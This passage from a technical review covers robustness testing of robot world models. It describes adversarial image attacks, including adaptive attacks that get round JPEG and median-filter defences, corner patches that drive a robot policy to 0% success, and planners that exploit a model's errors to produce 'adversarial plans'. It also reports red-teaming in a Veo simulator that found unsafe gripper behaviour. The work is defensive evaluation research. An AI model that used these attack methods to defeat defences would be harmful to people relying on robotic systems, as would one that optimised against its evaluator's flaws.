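Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks on only some of the frames in four DMC tasks. The scores below are averages over the five attacks, excluding random noise.

| Attacked frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
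| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half does more harm than attacking the second, even though the number of altered frames is the same. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that early errors stay in the agent's memory. But under sparse attacks, with three clean frames between them, R2-Dreamer scores almost as well as under random noise, so its memory seems to recover within a few frames. The early damage may last mainly because the agent has fallen over or moved the wrong object, which would also happen to an agent without memory. Resetting the recurrent state at the halfway point would help separate the two explanations. If the agent still did badly after the reset, the state of the scene would be the more likely cause.

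### Defences and attacks that take them into account

Many attacks depend on fine pixel patterns, and a simple filter can remove these before the image reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and added random noise. They measured the share of the lost performance that each defence restored:

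$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

If an agent scores 900 on clean images, 300 under attack and 600 with the defence, the recovery is 0.5.

The result depends on whether the attacker knows about the filter. A non-adaptive attack ignores the filter when searching for harmful changes, while an adaptive attack searches for changes that still do harm after filtering. The rounding in JPEG compression gives no useful gradient, so the attacker computes the gradient using a smooth approximation instead. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

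Compression and the median filter recovered the most performance against non-adaptive attacks, but much of this benefit disappeared against adaptive ones. Added noise lost less, mainly because it had recovered little and sometimes made performance worse. Filtering helped most when the robot had to slide a plate and least when the agent had to balance a pole, probably because a filter that blurs the attack also blurs the thin pole.

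A non-adaptive test shows only how the defended model handles perturbations made for the undefended one. To support a claim that a defence makes a model robust, evaluators have to attack the model and the defence together.

### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

A search can miss the most harmful changes, so an attack can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust. A planner that succeeds in 32% of episodes under attack has a worst-case success rate of at most 32% on those episodes, but one that succeeds in 90% could still have any worst-case rate up to 90%.

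*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of attack matters, testing the agent DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 DMC tasks. Its program tries different attack methods, budgets, step counts and random restarts, and uses the results to choose what to try next. It starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour.

| How the settings were found | Normalised loss of reward, Atari | Normalised loss of reward, DMC |
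|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.446 | 0.352 |
| An earlier automated search method | 0.497 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.682 |

The agent is the same in every row, but it looks about twice as fragile in the last one. The best attack method differed between the two groups of tasks, so no single method would have been enough. The program can also choose the budget, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes to the image rather than from a weakness that random search missed at the same budget. Comparing results at each fixed budget would settle this.

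In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, which are robot policies that learn to predict future images as well as actions. They used a visible patch in one corner, covering 6.5% of the input, instead of faint changes everywhere. They optimised the patch once, on six images from a single task, using only the public encoder that several such models share.

| Patch in the image | Success rate of the model FastWAM on 40 tasks |
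|---|---|
| None | 97.65% |
| Random pixels, upper left | 81.45% |
| Optimised for the upper left and placed there | 0% |
| The same patch, moved to another corner | 93.5% to 95.0% |
| Optimised again for each of the other corners | 0% |
| Two patches optimised for other kinds of robot policy | 75.85% and 76.55% |

Anyone who tested FastWAM with the moved patch would have concluded it was almost immune. The patch's size mattered just as much as its position, since enlarging it from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input lowered success from 65.60% to 3.85%.

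Several simple checks can expose a weak attack. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and a larger budget should do at least as much as a smaller one. With a very large budget the model should fail completely, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the search is probably too weak, and the score is weak evidence of the model's robustness. For an attack with a specific target, the evaluator can also show the model that target directly, as in the test with the false goal.

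### Attacking video models without a true future

With an interactive video model, a user supplies one image and then steers through the generated scene with camera movements or key presses. This creates two further problems for an attacker. There is no recording of what should have happened next, so the attacker can't measure the prediction error. The attacker also has to alter the image before knowing which way the user will steer. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) addresses both problems through the attack's objective.

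The attacker could in principle compare the attacked video with the model's own video from the clean image. But that would mean computing gradients through the whole generated video, which takes far too much computation. Shen and colleagues attack an earlier stage. The models they tested create each chunk of video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the model sees a mixture of a true chunk $z$ and noise $n$,

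$$z_u = (1-u)\,z + u\,n,$$

and learns to predict the direction $n - z$, called the velocity, which separates the two. Computing $z_u$ normally requires the true future $z$. When $u$ is close to 1, however, the mixture is almost pure noise, so the attacker can use $n$ on its own. The model also expects earlier frames as history, and the attacker fills this gap by repeating the altered image.

With these substitutes, the attacker can ask for the model's velocity $\hat v$ without knowing any future frame. The most effective objective simply makes the velocity small:

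$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le B}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\hat v(x+\delta, \tau)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of controls. A model with too small a velocity removes too little noise and leaves the scene grey and unfinished. Each chunk then becomes history for the next one, so the damage builds up.

For the unknown controls, the basic version draws a new random sequence at every step of the search. A stronger version looks for the controls under which the attack works worst and trains the perturbation on those:

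$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le B}\; \max_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\hat v(x+\delta, \tau)\|^2\,\big].$$

Gradients with respect to the controls are hard to obtain, so the inner search uses an evolutionary method that tries many camera paths and concentrates on the most resistant ones.

Shen and colleagues attacked 100 images for each of two models, Astra, which takes continuous camera movements as input, and Matrix-Game 2.0, which takes discrete game actions. They generated three videos per image. Geometric inconsistency measures how badly a video's frames fit together as views of one three-dimensional scene.

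| Model and input | Image quality | Geometric inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, clean | 0.690 | 0.151 |
| Astra, random noise | 0.680 | 0.150 |
| Astra, small velocity | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| Astra, small velocity and resistant controls | 0.524 | 0.265 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, clean | 0.648 | 0.098 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, random noise | 0.647 | 0.101 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, small velocity | 0.442 | 0.204 |

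The basic attack works on both models. Searching for resistant controls added very little on Astra, so random controls seem to cover the camera paths in this test well enough.

Shen and colleagues' measurements show that the attack leaves the video full of noise, a failure at the lower levels of Yu and colleagues' ladder. Shen and colleagues present the attack as a test of whether the models' learned dynamics are stable, but a noisy video reveals little about how the model would have moved the objects in it. To test the dynamics, an attack would have to leave the picture sharp while making a push or a turn produce the wrong result.

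The effect also depends on the exact pixels. In a smaller test with ten images, ordinary JPEG compression reversed about nine tenths of the damage on both measures in the table. Shen and colleagues did not report an attack that accounts for compression, so this result can't show that compression is a reliable defence. But the perturbation would probably lose most of its effect on a website that compresses uploaded images.

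### Keeping the cases that a reference model fails

An evaluator can also build an adversarial split without altering any images, by running a reference model on a large ordinary test set and keeping only the cases the model fails. This method needs no gradients, and every case in the split is natural. For Push-T, the evaluator could run LeWorldModel on thousands of pairs of starts and goals and keep the failures.

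One objection is that such a split is unfair to the reference model. With a success rate of 87%, LeWorldModel would fail 130 of 1,000 episodes, and it would score 0% on those 130 by construction. A second model with the same overall success rate but unrelated failures would score about 87% on them, so the split would show a large gap between two equally good models. Phang and colleagues raised this problem for tests of language models in 2021, after finding that the ranking of models could depend on which model had selected the cases.

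Chance makes the comparison worse because LeWorldModel's planner draws its candidate plans at random, so it may fail an episode once and succeed on the next attempt. If bad luck caused all 130 failures, a second run of the same model on the same episodes would also succeed about 87% of the time. Shen and colleagues' test of resistant controls has a mild form of this problem, because they compared their two attacks on the ten images where the basic attack had done the least damage. The stronger version did slightly better, but repeating the basic attack with new random draws might also have improved on its first result.

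Selecting failures also concentrates faulty cases. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 original episodes (2%) are impossible, for instance because the goal is out of reach. All 20 end up among the 130 failures, where they account for 15%. The evaluator should therefore confirm that each case has a solution, as with a shifted test set.

The split also becomes outdated, because it contains cases that were hard for one model at one time. A later model may handle all of them and have new weaknesses that the split doesn't test, so rising scores would overstate the progress. Stored adversarial images have the same problem, because their effect on other models varies. On one reaching task, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made for Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the other agents' scores to about 0.24, while those made for Dreamer lowered them only to about 0.45.

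A fairer design uses several different models to select the test cases and excludes all of those models from the ranking. Models should fail repeatedly on the selected cases, under different random seeds. For pixel attacks, publishing the search procedure and running it against every model is better than publishing a fixed set of images. Each model is then tested on perturbations tailored to its own weaknesses, with the same perturbation budget and amount of computation.

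### Whether pixel attacks are realistic

Critics object that nobody is likely to attack a robot this way. The attacker would need the model's weights and a way to alter the images between the camera and the model. Zhang and colleagues concede that attacking every frame may be unrealistic. Their perturbation budgets also go up to at least 0.12. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 31 of 255 colour levels, which a person may well notice. Bhosikar and colleagues also worked with digital images and public weights, and they used the simulator to draw the false scene.

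The objection is weaker for some attacks. The attack on LeWorldModel's goal image requires one change to one file before the episode starts, and a monitor that compares predictions with camera images would never check that file. Public encoders are also common, so an attacker often has the weights of at least part of the system, and TAPDreamer needed only those weights.

A second reply is that the attacks measure a worst case, whether or not an attacker exists. This is reasonable as long as the claim covers only changes within the budget. A model that fails under a change of 4/255 has harmful inputs very close to ordinary ones. But the noise controls show that random camera noise will almost never produce those inputs, so the success rate under attack does not estimate how often the robot will fail in normal use. An attack also cannot guarantee robustness, which would require an upper bound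 on the error over all changes within the budget. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not certify robustness.

Attacks can also help to find out which component is fragile, provided the evaluator does more than compare objectives. Lu and colleagues traced their patch through the encoder. Before the layer that combines information from different parts of the image, less than 1% of the disturbance lay outside the area of the patch. After that layer, the figure was 71%. When they restored the layer's clean values and left everything else as it was, most of the disturbance outside the patch disappeared. This is direct evidence that the layer spreads the damage, and it suggests where a defence could act. For a model's predictions, *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) offers a related measurement. It runs the same actions from a clean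 and an altered image and records how far the two rollouts drift apart. Because the actions are identical, a planner's reaction to the change can't affect the result. (A planner can also cause such failures with no altered image at all, since its own search may end in what *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) calls adversarial plans.)

The most direct answer to the critics is to use changes that someone could make in the physical world. A patch is easier to realise than a faint pattern over the whole image, because an attacker can print it. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports 50 trials of each of two tasks with and without the attack, which used a printed patch 18 centimetres wide mounted in front of a robot's camera. The robot's policy had no world model. Lu and colleagues report that their patch cut FastWAM's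 success rate on a real robot arm from 92% to 0%, although their ethics statement describes all the experiments as simulated.

A printed patch has to work from different distances and angles and under changing light. The evaluator can account for these variations by averaging the search objective over many simulated views, just as an adaptive attack averages over random noise. The resulting patch usually does less damage than one optimized for a single image, but its success rate is closer to what an attacker could achieve on a real table.

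## Testing with action sequences that the training data lack

A world model can predict expert behaviour on Push-T almost perfectly and still be wrong about pushes that no expert would make. Image attacks can miss this weakness because they change the images but not the actions. An evaluator can find it by giving the model unfamiliar actions in an ordinary scene.

### Observational and interventional prediction

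Observational prediction means predicting what usually happens next, and interventional prediction means predicting what a chosen action would cause. Suppose half the blocks on a desk are heavy, half are light, and all look the same. An expert who can feel the weight pushes light blocks gently and heavy blocks hard. The table shows how far a block moves.

| Push | Light block | Heavy block | Average in the expert's recordings | Average if the push ignores the weight |
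|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2 cm | 0 cm | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| Hard | 6 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |

Every block in the recordings moves 2 cm, so a model trained on them can learn that force does not affect how far a block moves. The model would have no error on held-out recordings of the same expert, and training on more such recordings would not correct the mistake.

Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which a model can learn interventional predictions from recordings alone. No hidden factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the data must cover the actions in question. The example violates both conditions because the weight is hidden and nobody ever pushes a light block hard. The first condition holds in a simulator that records everything the controller observed, so coverage is the main problem there.

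A direct test compares the effects of two action sequences, $A$ and $A'$, from the same starting state:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = d\big(\Phi(\tau^{A}), \Phi(\tau^{A'})\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau^{A}), \Phi(\hat\tau^{A'})\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the true trajectory, $\hat\tau$ is the predicted one, $\Phi$ extracts the quantity of interest (such as the T-shaped block's final position), and $d$ is a distance. Suppose $A$ pushes the block 20 pixels to the right and $A'$ misses it. If the model predicts movements of 12 and 8 pixels, each prediction is off by only 8 pixels. But the predicted difference is 4 pixels instead of 20, so the model misses four fifths of the action's effect.

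### Detours in a model of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested models of taxi routes on unfamiliar actions. They turned trips in Manhattan into sequences of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The true world model is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained the shortest routes between pairs of points, another the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third random walks.

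On ordinary tests, nearly 100% of the models' predicted directions were legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal direction. They chose this direction at random for random detours, and for adversarial detours they used the legal direction to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A route to the destination always remained. The table gives the percentage of valid routes, with random detours before the slash and adversarial detours after it.

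| Detour rate per step | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on noisy shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 / 99 | 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 |
| 1% | 69 / 66 | 52 / 64 | 99 / 100 |
| 10% | 8 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 100 / 100 |
| 50% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 93 |
| 75% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 74 / 51 |

The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 steps, so at a detour rate of 1% per step, roughly a third of routes would contain a detour. About the same share became invalid, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. The model trained on random walks, which include every kind of turn, produced a far smaller share of invalid routes. Model size does not explain the difference, because the model trained on noisy shortest paths was equally large. The random-walk model did have about three times as many training sequences, so the amount of data may have contributed.

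Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when it could not fit a route onto the real map. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. Scattered errors did not explain these streets, because when the researchers corrupted true routes at the same error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. A model can therefore handle most detours without having a coherent map.

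The percentages come from 2024 models trained only on routes, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the test design is still useful. A 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examines how a trained model tends to generalize from new data. Its "inductive bias probe" repeatedly fits the model to small synthetic datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then checks how closely the model's extrapolations follow that world model's rules. For a model trained on planetary orbits, the probe would check whether the extrapolations follow Newtonian mechanics.

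Balogh and Jelasity (2026) developed an adversarial version of the test with chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained models on move sequences and had an attacker play White against them, using only legal moves. The attack succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move. The table gives the success rates against models trained on random legal games.

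| How the attacker chooses moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal move the model considers most likely | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| A random legal move | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The legal move the model considers least likely | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| The legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

The third row uses the same rule as the adversarial detours, which steers the game into unfamiliar positions without aiming for an error. Against the model trained on the most data, this rule was less effective than random moves, but the directed attack still succeeded almost every time. An evaluator who used only the detour rule would have concluded that twenty times more data had nearly halved the problem.

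Unfamiliar actions do not always cause more errors. A model trained on 16 million human games gave an illegal reply in 10.7% of games when its opponent moved at random, compared with 28.7% when its opponent played the model's own preferred moves. Random opponents probably lose quickly, which leaves the model fewer turns in which to make an error.

### Why a planner acts as an adversary

A planner tends to choose action sequences that the model overrates, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 300 candidates are equally good and the model's scoring errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The candidate with the best score is then overrated by about 2.9 standard deviations on average, rising to about 3.8 with 9,000 candidates. The actual effect is smaller because real candidates resemble one another, but even a model with no overall bias will tend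 to overrate the plan that the planner selects.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measured this by executing the planner's current plan after every round of its search. On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door, DINO-WM's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though their predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing between candidates mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

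The paper defines a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that the plan from at least one earlier round solves but the final plan fails. The rate ranged from 0% to 68% across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. On Push-T it was at most 8% for all three models tested, so exploitation is a minor problem for those planners on that task.

Limiting each of the planner's actions to the range in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the rate on Cube stayed at 16%. The model could mispredict a sequence in the Cube plans even when each action in it was ordinary. On Wall, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

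The cause on Wall was a fault in the data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model's error on validation data still looked normal. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5%. Frequent replanning can hide such a fault. Success on Wall was 88% with short searches and a second plan.

On Cube, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner against a frozen LeWorldModel. The planner exploited the model's false prediction that the cube would attach to the robot arm even when the grasp had missed. Fine-tuning the model on real outcomes of the planner's attempts, including its failures, and then retraining the planner raised success on the harder goals from 83.4% to 88.6%. For PLDM, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. After fine-tuning, the evaluator has to repeat the search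 for exploitable errors, because the new model may have different ones.

### The exploitability gap

Yu and colleagues propose a measure of this effect. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy or planner optimised inside the world model, $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ the return the model predicts for it, and $J(\hat\pi)$ its return in the real environment or a trusted simulator. The exploitability gap is

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi).$$

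If the model predicts that a planner will succeed in 90% of episodes and the planner succeeds in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Some of this gap may arise because the model overestimates success for policies in general, so the evaluator should calculate the same difference for a policy that nobody optimised inside the model. If the model predicts 65% for that policy and its actual success rate is 60%, general overestimation accounts for about 5 points of the planner's gap and optimisation for the other 45.

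A small gap alone does not show that a model is useful, because a planner that fails both in the model and in reality also has a gap near zero. The evaluator should report the real success rate alongside the gap. For a model that predicts no rewards, such as LeWorldModel, the evaluator can compute the gap by subtracting the predicted final distance to the goal from the distance the plan achieves in reality, using the same encoder for both.

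### TD-MPC2 on recorded data

TD-MPC2 is a world-model agent that plans using learned predictions of reward and value. It normally learns online, by trying actions in the environment and training on the results. Maes and colleagues instead trained it offline, on a fixed set of expert Push-T trajectories. All the methods in the table used the same data, and each result covers 50 episodes.

| Method | Success on Push-T |
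|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% |
| DINO-WM | 92% |
| PLDM | 78% |
| Copying the expert's actions, with no world model | 75% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% |

The data contained enough information to solve the task. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 generates actions outside the data and that its predictor gets their outcomes wrong. In a plot of its internal states, trajectories that followed the expert stayed among the training states, while trajectories from TD-MPC2's own policy quickly drifted away, which supports the first part of this explanation. A programming error is unlikely, because the same code roughly matched or beat a strong method without a world model when trained online on nine standard control tasks.

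The plot does not show whether the model overrated the unfamiliar actions or TD-MPC2 learned poor value estimates, which could happen because expert data contain few failures. The exploitability gap would help separate the two explanations, since a high predicted return for the drifting trajectories would suggest exploitation. Online training can correct both problems because each bad plan adds its true outcome to the data.

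### Running independent policies in a frozen model

An agent can also score well with a poor world model when the two learn together. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five world-model agents on the video game Pong and then froze their world models. They let an outside policy, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen model. Balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and one model responded wrongly to the player's actions. When the agents' own policies had played in the same models, the games had looked consistent.

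They then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's original learning method, and tested it in 20 real games. Returns in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The pattern extends beyond Pong. For each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games, though each agent had only one training run.

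Lu and colleagues suggest that during ordinary training a world model needs to be accurate only near the current policy, because new data keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models at different stages while the policies continued to learn. Performance fell for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, fell less clearly for TWISTER, and did not fall for Simulus. STORM showed no steady trend. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

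The real returns also don't show whether the new policies exploited their models' errors. A policy could have earned high returns inside the model by exploiting those errors, or it could have learned nothing because the ball kept vanishing. The return inside the model would distinguish these cases. The models' errors with the ball did cause some of the damage. When Lu and colleagues trained new world models with an extra penalty for errors in the ball's region, policies trained inside four of the five models improved by 5.8 to 12.0 points in the real game. The policy trained inside STORM, whose main fault was its response to actions, did not improve.

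*PlayWorld* (2026) applied the frozen-model design to physical robots. The researchers ran 18 policies of varying quality, each in 20 real trials and 50 trials inside each world model. When a policy produced interactions rare in the training data, the comparison models tended to drift towards familiar outcomes or generate unrealistic motion, and some rollouts showed successes that did not happen in reality. The PlayWorld model learned from robots' undirected play, and its predictions broadly matched the real distribution of failures.

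The AI company Reka built its benchmark, *WorldModelGym*, around independent policies. In the first version, a frozen policy acts in the real environment but sees only the world model's predictions. The score is the share of the policy's normal return that it keeps. If it earns 800 with real images and 600 with predicted ones, the score is 0.75. Reka fixes the policy in advance because an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid situations where that model is wrong.

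Reka has since changed the test to a choice among five action sequences, four that look alike and one that is random. The world model predicts the total reward of each from the same starting state, and the benchmark selects the sequence with the highest prediction. Since Reka has already run all five in the real environment, it can calculate

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{picked}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

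In an example where a robot presses a button, the five action sequences have true rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of $348/587 = 0.59$. Reka describes a regret of 1 as no better than random, but here it means picking the random sequence, which has the lowest reward. Guessing among the five with equal probability would give an average regret of 0.58, so an evaluator should calculate the chance level for each question. Reka publishes models' results on a leaderboard that opened on 28 July 2026.

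The new version requires little computation and works for any model that predicts rewards. However, a model that chooses well among five prepared sequences may still overrate one of the thousands a planner would consider.

### Which action sources to use, and in what order

The stages below go from the most familiar actions to those chosen to cause failure. Every stage should use the same starting states where possible, so that only the actions change.

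| Stage | Source of the actions | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out expert sequences | The model has not learned even the familiar behaviour, or the data are faulty |
| 2 | Random actions, and expert sequences with detours | The model relies on the expert's habits and needs more varied training actions |
| 3 | Independent policies of different strengths | The model is wrong in situations that particular policies reach, so it may misjudge those policies |
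| 4 | The planner that will use the model | The search exploits optimistic errors, or the planner's score is a poor measure of progress |
| 5 | An adversarial search within the permitted actions | Harmful sequences exist, though ordinary use may rarely produce them |

If the model fails at stage 1, the later results are hard to interpret, so the evaluator should fix that problem first. At stage 2, the evaluator should count how often the dot touches the block, because random actions may mostly move the dot through empty space. In that case, a low error is little evidence that the model predicts pushing accurately.

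At stage 4, executing the plan after every round shows whether the search found a good plan and then abandoned it. Trying a second planner also helps. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides a planner's failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, scoring rule and budget, and search error is the rest. On Wall, stopping after 11 rounds instead of 30 reduced failures from 61% to 44%, so at least 17 percentage points were search error by this definition, even though the model's mistakes had misled the search. The division shows how much a better planner could gain, but the evaluator still has to find out why the original one failed.

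For stage 5, Yu and colleagues recommend searching for the action sequences with the highest predicted value, within set limits on the actions, and then executing them. On a physical robot, the evaluator runs only the sequences that pass a safety check. In a simulator, the search can also maximise the difference between the predicted and true outcomes, which finds pessimistic errors as well as optimistic ones.

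Pessimistic errors are easy to miss at stage 4, because a planner never executes a good plan that the model underrates. The expert sequences from stage 1 can reveal some of these errors. If a sequence reaches the goal in the simulator but the model predicts failure, a planner using that model would probably reject a working solution.

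## Red-teaming with altered scenes and checking predictions against reality

In red-teaming, testers change a scene in ways that seem likely to cause a failure. With a real robot this is slow and sometimes dangerous, because someone has to put a hand next to the gripper or leave scissors on a laptop. Researchers therefore do much of the search for failures with edited images or inside a world model. They then have to check that the failures they find would also happen in reality.

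### Predicting failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced the title term for finding the conditions that make a robot policy fail, and estimating how much its success rate would drop, without running the robot under those conditions. Their method uses no world model. An image editor alters photographs of ordinary scenes, for instance by adding a person beside the table, and a vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request. The method then measures how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the policy's internal representation.

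For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary scenes, Majumdar and colleagues choose a distance that about 35% of held-out ordinary images exceed. If 90% of the edited images exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%. The share of images beyond this distance need not match the failure rate, so they tested the rule in more than 500 trials with a robot arm, covering 12 changes and two policies. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. In one case, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

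The method uses only the first image of an episode, so it can't detect that an object is heavier if it looks the same. It also doesn't show what the robot would do wrong.

### The Veo study

A world model can simulate the rest of an episode. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given images from four cameras and the robot's planned poses, the model generates the next images, which the policy uses to choose its next actions.

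This study used the world model to red-team a policy, so the team first had to test the model's own out-of-distribution accuracy. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight policy versions and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box.

The first comparison used 80 combinations of ordinary scenes and instructions. People marked each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

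For the OOD comparison, an image model edited the picture from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team ran five of the policies in the edited scenes inside the world model, then rebuilt those scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran the same policies there.

| Axis | Change to the scene | Predicted effect on the strongest policy |
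|---|---|---|
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Moderate |
| Small distractor | A soft toy about 8 to 10 cm long | Small |
| Large distractor | A soft toy about 25 to 30 cm long | Small |
| New object | An unfamiliar object to pick up, with a matching instruction | Large |

Unlike a factor shift in a simulator, these edits need no three-dimensional model of the toy or the cloth, but the editor may also change something else in the picture. The objects were new to the policies, but Veo's pretraining on web video may have included similar ones, which is an advantage for a model used to evaluate those policies.

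The videos also suggested that the strongest policy failed because it favored familiar objects. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

### Measuring errors in a ranking

To score the rankings, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $V_{ij}$ equal $|R_i - R_j|$ if the world model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For $n$ policies,

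$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j V_{ij}.$$

Each policy therefore contributes its worst ordering mistake, measured by the real difference between the two policies. The following figures are invented.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Z | 50% | 35% | 0.10 |

The model ranks Y and Z in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 \approx 0.07$. Confusing similar policies adds little to the score, and the score is unaffected by every prediction being 15 to 30 points too low. It also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. Reversing the whole order would give only $(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 \approx 0.27$, the worst possible score for these three policies, although the scale nominally runs to 1.

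For the strongest policy, the team ranked the axes instead of policies. The MMRV was 0.06, so any mistakes in the order involved conditions with similar real success rates. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this figure is uncertain because it rests on only a handful of conditions. When the team compared the five policies on each axis, the predictions were most reliable for backgrounds and distractors. Every policy did badly with new objects, so there was little difference to predict.

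Predicted success was again lower than real success under these shifts. Neither measure penalises this gap or compares individual episodes. A world model could predict the right number of failures but in the wrong episodes, which matters for red-teaming because each finding is a single episode.

Choromanski and colleagues list several limitations. Contact is hard to simulate, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The episodes last only eight seconds, people have to score them, and generating the video is slow.

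This model's accuracy is also weak evidence of how accurate other models are. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, using five policies. The best model's predicted success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's. A second run of the simulator reached 0.94, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

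### Searching for unsafe behaviour

After testing edited scenes, the Google DeepMind team looked for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of a request and a picture of a tabletop scene, then filtered them with the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard and the safe action depended on both the picture and the request. The pair also had to contain some ambiguity, such as which of two bottles to pick up, where to put it, how to hold a knife, or how to move around a person. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without a simulation.

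The strongest policy moved the simulated gripper into contact with a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" It also closed a laptop when told to, even though a pair of scissors was still inside. The team then rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

Repeating the two findings on hardware was essential to their credibility, because the four axes on which the team had measured the model's accuracy did not include hands or scissors. The study gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how many simulated failures would recur on a real robot. To find dangers that the world model missed, testers would also have to physically rebuild some of the scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

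### Recorded failures as a test of the world model

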